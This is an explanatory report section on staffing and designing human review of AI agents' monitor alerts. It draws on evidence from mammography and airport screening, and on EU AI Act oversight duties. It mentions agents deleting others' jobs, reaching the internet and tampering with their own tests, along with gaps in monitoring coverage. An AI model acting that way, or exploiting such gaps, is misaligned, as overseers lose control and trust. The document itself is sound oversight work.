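Every measure so far depends on an item reaching a reviewer or on somebody deciding to test for a problem. A coverage map lists the risks, the systems in which they could arise and the hours when those systems run. For each combination, the team records when somebody last examined it, how and by whom. Here are four rows from a hypothetical map:

| Risk | System and hours | Last examined | Reason for the gap |
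|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes other people's jobs | Coding agents, weekdays | Last week, by the quality team | None |
| Agent deletes other people's jobs | Coding agents, weekends | **Never** | No reviewer on duty |
| Agent reaches the internet | Cybersecurity tests, all hours | **Never** | No monitor installed |
| Agent tampers with its own tests | Training runs, nights | Five months ago, by on-call staff | 300 flags waiting |

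The last column separates overload from other causes. More reviewing hours might fill the weekend gap and clear the 300 flags, but someone would still have to install the missing monitor. An entry should also lapse when the team changes the model, the monitor or a filter.

*Aviation Security*, a 2016 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that nearly 14% of airports had reported no threat-projection results to the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) for the 2013 fiscal year. At some airports, staff had switched the projections off for an extended period because the software on new X-ray machines was incompatible. Others hadn't uploaded their results. The TSA had no process for checking whether every airport reported, and an average of the results it did receive could not have revealed the gaps.

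The audit also shows why the map should record who ran each test. When a contractor repeated covert tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had when local staff ran the tests. TSA officials suspected that screeners had often recognised the local testers.

A map also shows the limits of a company's claims. Pistillo and colleagues point out that Anthropic's published figures on monitoring cover only its "most-used internal platform". A map would give every other platform its own row.

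A complete map soon contains too many combinations to test. Twenty risks in ten systems over four parts of the week give 800, and testing each one every quarter would take about 60 tests a week. Teams have to start with the combinations where a missed problem would do the most damage. In a later audit, GAO concluded that the TSA had improved its covert testing but still needed to base more of its tests on risk.

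### Gaming and surveillance

Reviewers can meet almost any single target without reviewing well. They can close items in batches to raise output, or leave a transcript open during lunch to raise their recorded reading time. *Flow-by-Flow* describes another shortcut, in which overloaded reviewers judge submissions by the applicant's reputation instead of the content.

A catch rate is just as easy to game, because a reviewer who escalates everything catches every seeded problem. Managers therefore also need the false-alarm rate, which the airport study could not calculate. They can measure it by including harmless test cases prepared in the same way as the bad ones, which also keeps reviewers from assuming that every odd-looking item is a planted problem.

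Monitoring individuals can itself do harm. In the European Union, screeners whose projection scores fall below a threshold must take extra training, and some airports attach rewards or penalties to the scores. According to GAO, TSA officers said that anxiety over parts of their annual certification hurt their performance. TSA then spread the tests over the year and allowed practice attempts at some of them. Pass rates rose, but the practice attempts could have raised them without improving anyone's screening.

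Individual scores based on small samples are unfair as well as stressful. A reviewer who catches eight of ten seeded cases could have a true catch rate from about 49% to 94%. Managers can avoid most of this unfairness by telling staff that seeded cases exist, giving each person their results privately and judging only the team's total.

A team total can hide one reviewer who misses every cybersecurity problem. The manager could break the results down by type of problem and, if the results for one type look weak, plant more cases of that type before deciding whether anyone needs training.

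## Trials of staffing and workflow changes

The best trials of remedies for reviewer overload come from breast screening and airport security. None of them involved people who review AI agents, so a manager choosing a remedy has to judge how well each result applies to AI oversight.

### Letting software sort the work

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard screening or to AI-supported screening, in which software first scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist then read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, MASAI is the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results.

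*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added data on the cancers that screening missed.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
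| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers that appeared after a clear result | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

The result for missed cancers is less decisive. The trial was designed to show that AI support did not raise the rate of missed cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI support therefore narrowly met the 20% limit, but the trial did not establish that it reduces missed cancers.

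Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared over the following two years. Some of the other additional cancers might have appeared later, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, presents the extra detections as a benefit because most were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. But 23 of the 76 had not invaded the surrounding tissue. If some of those would have stayed harmless, the rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% overstates the benefit to patients.

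An earlier British trial, CADET II, tested older detection software. According to *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, one radiologist with the software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two radiologists found 7.06. The single radiologist recalled 3.9% of women for further tests, compared with 3.4% for the pair, so replacing the second reading with software added five recalls per 1,000 women.

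### When the MASAI result transfers

The MASAI researchers could count missed cancers because a missed cancer usually grows until somebody diagnoses it, but they had to wait for those diagnoses. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the last participants completed their two years of follow-up by December 2025, three years after the last women joined.

Some failures of AI agents are also easy to notice. The owners will probably complain if an agent deletes other people's jobs, but an agent that quietly weakens a test of its own behaviour may leave nothing to notice later. In such cases, a filter that discards real problems produces the same records as a good one, with fewer items to read and no complaints. A company that wants to repeat MASAI's success therefore needs another way to find the problems its filter misses, such as seeding known cases or carefully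 reading a random sample of discarded items.

A trial of a staffing or workflow change needs enough missed incidents to compare between groups. The main result of MASAI, a mammography trial, is based on 175 cancers that appeared after a clear screen. A company that learned of ten missed incidents a year would take more than 17 years to collect as many.

Another difference is that at least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, and the software only selected which ones got a second reading. The trial therefore supports using a monitor to set how much attention each transcript gets. It gives much less support to a filter like Anthropic's, which discards 95% of flags before anyone reads them.

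In *AI-assisted system improves the work efficiency of cytologists*, a study of cervical screening, software classed about 70% of slides as normal. Specialists disagreed with the software on 1.72% of these 29,625 slides, so a clinic that left them all unread would have missed about 510 abnormalities. The paper describes the risk as low because these abnormalities were low-grade or uncertain. An AI company using a similar filter would have to check whether the filter's mistakes are as mild.

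Software can also get better at finding the problems people already catch without getting better at finding the ones they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography system on past cases. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For cancers that appeared after a clear screening result, the figure stayed at about 45%. A company that tests a new monitor only on incidents its staff already caught could see a similar improvement without learning whether the monitor finds the incidents they miss.

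### Two readers instead of one

Studies of double reading find that a second person catches more problems, but their estimates of how many more vary. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 Dutch mammograms. Two radiologists read each one without knowing the other's opinion, and the programme recalled every woman either radiologist flagged.

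The first reader found 616 cancers and the second found 82 more. The second reader also added 530 false alarms, between six and seven for each additional cancer. Finding one more cancer took about 1,200 second readings.

These figures also show how much two readers' mistakes overlap. The study traced 866 cancers, including those that appeared after a clear screening result. The first reader found 71% of them and missed 250. An equally good second reader whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's would have found about 178 of those 250, but the second reader found only 82. Some of the cancers were probably invisible to anyone at the time. An oversight team that adds a second reviewer with the same training should likewise expect that reviewer to catch fewer of the first reviewer's misses than their individual catch rates suggest.

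*Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* found a smaller gain. Among 28,636 women, double reading detected 148 cancers and single reading 137, and the difference in cancers per 1,000 women could easily be due to chance. A meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues (2023) cite puts the gain at 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, about half the gain in the Dutch study.

Coolen and colleagues warn that radiologists might read differently when no colleague will check their work. If they are less careful because they expect a second reading, they find less than they would working alone, and the study overstates the value of the second reading.

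A second reader may help more if its mistakes differ from the first reader's. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* describes a study of 55,581 women in which a radiologist paired with AI found 261 of 269 cancers, two radiologists found 250, and AI alone found 246. The 269 include only cancers that at least one reading flagged, so the study doesn't show how many cancers every reading missed.

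Double reading suits oversight teams best for items where a miss would do the most harm. Reading everything twice halves the number of items a team can cover, and in the MASAI trial, radiologists found more cancers when they gave second readings only to the mammograms that software rated riskiest. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, which may explain part of the gain, because the trial did not test the markings separately from the sorting.

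### Breaks, rotation and workload limits

Screeners at European airports may read X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, then must take a ten-minute break or rotate to another task. According to *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), the limit did not come from research on X-ray screening.

In an airport experiment, screeners working for up to an hour detected about as many simulated threats as colleagues on 20-minute shifts. Screeners at one checkpoint were randomly assigned to one of the two shift lengths for 18 weeks, and 41 of them completed enough sessions to analyse. Among those with the longer limit, the share of threats detected held steady during a session at low and average workloads, but when images arrived quickly, screeners sped up and missed more threats as the session went on.

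Buser and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez, in which detection declined only when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute. At those speeds, the share of threats they detected fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so the miss rate more than doubled.

Screeners in the airport experiment could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes rather than the full 60. This supports letting people choose when to stop, within a longer limit, but it does not show that requiring everyone to work the full hour would be safe.

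Several other tests of breaks found no effect on accuracy. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, screeners who took breaks during an hour of simulated work were no more accurate than those who worked straight through, although they felt less distress. Buser and colleagues also describe an experiment with novices that compared three break schedules and found no difference. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report a randomised trial in England, with more than a million women, in which the two readers went through each batch of mammograms in opposite orders so that they would not both be tired for the same cases. This made no difference either.

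Breaks can also increase false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that specialists returning after at least eight hours away initially recalled 5% of women for further tests, and that this rate fell as they worked. A break of 20 minutes or more partly reversed the fall, which led to more false alarms but no measurable gain in cancers found. For a safety team, more false alarms at the start of a shift may be acceptable if reviewers are also more willing to escalate real problems then.

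The main reason for breaks in AI oversight is therefore reviewers' wellbeing, though speed is a specific concern. A team with a fast queue should shorten sessions or slow the flow, while a team reading long transcripts at its own pace can be flexible. Evidence on rotation is weaker still, because both groups in the airport study could either rotate or rest after a session, and the study did not compare rotation with rest.

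Some regulators limit the amount of work as well as the hours. *Informatics applied to cytology* reports that in the US, as of 2008, a person could examine at most 100 cervical slides in eight hours and 12.5 in any hour, or one every 4.8 minutes. Laboratories could accept higher counts if software had already screened the slides, because the person then examined less of each slide.

A daily limit on the number of items works when they all take about as long to review. If one transcript takes ten minutes and another takes three and a half hours, it pushes reviewers towards the short ones. A limit on hours of careful reading would fit agent transcripts better.

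### Shift length

Research on hospital doctors gives the clearest evidence against very long shifts. A randomised trial by Landrigan and colleagues found that interns in intensive care made fewer medical errors after the hospital eliminated shifts of 24 hours or more, according to *Are Residents' Extended Shifts Associated With Adverse Events?*

The US survey *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* found a similar pattern. It collected 17,003 monthly reports from 2,737 interns and compared each intern's months with one another. The odds of reporting a significant error due to fatigue were 3.5 times as high in months with one to four extended shifts as in months with none, and 7.5 times as high in months with five or more. The comparison removes fixed differences between people, but the interns themselves decided which errors fatigue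 had caused, and someone who had just worked 24 hours would be more likely to blame tiredness.

Some studies of limits on doctors' total working hours found that complications or errors rose, while others found that they fell or did not change. *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education* concludes that the evidence is too weak to say that such limits make care safer. Shorter hours can mean more handovers, and the departing doctor may not pass on everything they know.

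*Doctors’ Extended Shifts as Risk to Practitioner and Patient* cites a 2011 review that found that the risk of an accident is twice as high around the twelfth hour of work as at the eighth. The review covered accidents in industries such as transport and health care, not flags that reviewers missed, but it still gives an oversight team a reason to prefer eight-hour shifts to twelve-hour ones.

### Covering every hour of the week

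To keep one seat filled for all 168 hours of the week, a company has to allow for absences. A person on a 40-hour week who loses eight weeks a year to holidays, illness and training works about 34 hours in an average week, so

people needed = 168 × seats ÷ 34

One seat takes five people and two seats take ten.

Five people together supply 170 hours a week, slightly less than the roughly 173 needed for 21 eight-hour shifts with a 15-minute overlap at each change. If one person resigns, the seat is empty for 32 hours a week. A team of ten covering two seats copes much better with a resignation, because it can still keep at least one person on duty at all times and has a single reviewer for only 30 hours a week.

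The person in the seat may have little to do most of the time. OpenAI's roughly 46 alerts a week would take about 23 hours to read, so a reviewer in a single seat staffed around the clock would be busy 14% of the time. The company would be paying five people to do the work of one so that it could answer alerts quickly. The reviewers could use the quiet hours to write seeded cases or read random discards.

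Even with one reviewer always on duty, about 6% of those alerts would wait more than half an hour behind earlier ones before being opened. A second reviewer on duty would cut this to about 0.1%. Both figures come from the Erlang C formula, which does not account for bursts. Two reviewers would not be enough if one faulty agent set off twenty alerts at once.

Paging people at home is cheaper, and OpenAI's three-minute response on a Sunday in September shows that it can be fast. But someone woken by alerts several times a night will be tired the next day. A company with offices in three time zones could instead have each office cover eight daytime hours. Each office would need two people to cover its 56 hours a week, including weekends. This would raise the total staff from five to six, but nobody would work at night.

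### Reserve staff and separate roles

The case for reserve staff is based on calculation rather than trials. The team of six in the queueing example can finish 12 cases an hour and normally receives 10. If testing before a release raises arrivals to 15 an hour for a 40-hour week, the team ends the week with 120 cases waiting. Once arrivals return to normal, it needs another 60 working hours to clear them.

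Two reserve reviewers would prevent a lasting backlog, but cases would still wait about 48 minutes on average. A third would cut the wait to about 10 minutes. These figures assume the reserves work as fast as everyone else. If they work at half speed, two add only one reviewer's capacity, and the backlog still grows. Reserves therefore need regular shifts during quiet periods to keep up their speed. The obvious candidates are researchers who know the model, but they are often busiest before a release and may want the release to go ahead.

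A team can also separate sorting from deep investigation. In the earlier example of uneven review times, nine cases in ten took ten minutes and the tenth took three and a half hours. If six people each take the next case in the queue, a new case waits about 44 minutes. If two people instead spend ten minutes on every case and pass the difficult ones to the other four, a new case waits about 12 minutes for its first look.

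However, a difficult case then waits roughly another hour and 40 minutes for an investigator. Separate roles make sense if the sorter can do something useful immediately, such as pausing the agent. They also add a stage at which the team can miss a problem. If sorters recognise 90% of real problems and investigators confirm 90% of those, the team catches 81%.

### Authority to stop a run

A sorter who can pause an agent needs permission to do so without first finding a manager. The incident in June 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a run need not stop, shows that staff also need to know when to use that power. A simple rule is to pause when

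chance that the alert is real × harm the pause would prevent > cost of the pause

If the harm would be 1,000 times as bad as pausing the agent, a responder should pause it whenever the chance of harm is above 0.1%. In the earlier monitoring example, about one flag in 107 was real, so a responder following this rule would pause the agent for every flag. Companies can apply the rule only to alerts about severe harm, or to a monitor with far fewer false positives.

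Incentives can make responders more reluctant to pause training, because colleagues will complain about a lost night of training but nobody can see an incident that a pause prevented. Managers can counter this by deciding in advance that no one will be penalised for a reasonable pause, and by practising with staged alerts.

Stopping an agent can also do damage. If it is halfway through moving a database, halting it may leave the data in two incomplete pieces. Engineers need to build in a safe stopping point before anyone needs it.

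### Four remedies compared

An overloaded team has four broad options. The times below are rough estimates for a company that already has a working monitor.

| Remedy | Main cost | Time to take effect | Failure it can introduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people | Salaries and training | Months | Inexperienced reviewers accept the machine's verdict |
| Automated first review | Building and auditing the filter | Weeks | People never see the real problems it discards |
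| Less inflow | Less research or product use | Hours | Users move work to routes nobody monitors |
| Automatic pause when nobody responds | Interrupted runs | Minutes, once built | Staff dismiss alerts unread to keep runs going |

Hiring is the only one of these that adds human judgement. Coolen and colleagues favour a second reader partly because radiologists accounted for less than 10% of the €66 cost of each Dutch screening examination in 2014. An AI company could make a similar argument if its reviewers cost little compared with the computing power they oversee. The usual objection is that there are too few qualified people. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* says that a shortage of experienced breast radiologists makes double reading hard to sustain in several countries, and qualified evaluators of AI systems are scarce too.

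Automated first review has the best trial evidence. In the announcement of MASAI's full results, quoted by AJMC, lead author Jessie Gommers argues that AI could ease the pressure on radiologists and free them for other clinical work. *Augmentation or erosion?* acknowledges that the strongest evidence of benefit comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, but also cites evidence that AI support can harm clinicians' reasoning. For oversight teams, the more pressing objection is that the automated first reviewer may have the same blind spots as the monitor. A company can reduce this risk by building the two differently and having people read a random sample of what the first reviewer discards.

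Reducing the amount of work sent for review is the fastest way to relieve reviewers without lowering the standard of review, so Naito's argument for capping output appeals most when a team is already behind. A company can run fewer agents until the queue clears. Critics can object that this loses work and that users will probably look for a way around the limit. The second worry is realistic, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already began with permission checks bypassed. A cap therefore works only if the company also checks for activity outside it.

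An automatic pause stops the agent if nobody answers an alert, so a shortage of reviewers delays research instead of reducing safety. OpenAI is developing such a pause with a 30-minute limit. But at 46 alerts a week and an average of 30 minutes to read each, about 42% of alerts would pass that limit before the one reviewer on duty could dismiss them. A second reviewer would reduce this only to about 37%, because most of the delay comes from careful reading rather than from waiting for a reviewer.

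The company could let a responder extend the deadline by confirming that they have started reading. That would prevent many needless pauses, but it would also let a hurried responder confirm and then turn to something else. A better version would allow one extension and record who asked for it.

The remedies take effect at different speeds, so a team can combine them. It can cut inflow today, install a filter next month and restore inflow once new reviewers have finished training. An automatic pause is worth keeping throughout, since even a well-staffed team will sometimes miss an alert.

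### What EU law requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for the providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems. Providers are companies that develop a system or sell it under their name, and deployers are organisations that use it. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something goes wrong, interpret and override its output, stop it safely, and remain aware of automation bias.

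Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create certain serious risks, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. An organisation whose on-call staff cannot get anyone to halt a dangerous system would therefore struggle to comply.

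The Act also requires a form of double reading. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Neither article sets a maximum number of outputs one person may oversee, a maximum shift length or a minimum time for each review. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A regulator could argue that a reviewer with forty seconds per case lacks "the necessary support", but the text gives no threshold. European airport screeners, by contrast, have a 20-minute limit in law.

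The law firm DLA Piper recommends that organisations record and analyse overrides, and use patterns of disagreement to improve monitoring and training. Doing so would provide some of the evidence a regulator needs to judge whether oversight works, but the override rate alone cannot show whether reviewers are overloaded.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply. Those standards could address workload more precisely than the Act does. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect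 another delay, because the new dates do not depend on when the standards appear.

Many existing systems may be exempt from the duties for longer. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities face a separate rule. The listed areas also do not obviously include an AI company's use of coding agents on its own software. Articles 14 and 26 may therefore have little direct effect on internal monitoring teams at AI laboratories, even after 2028.
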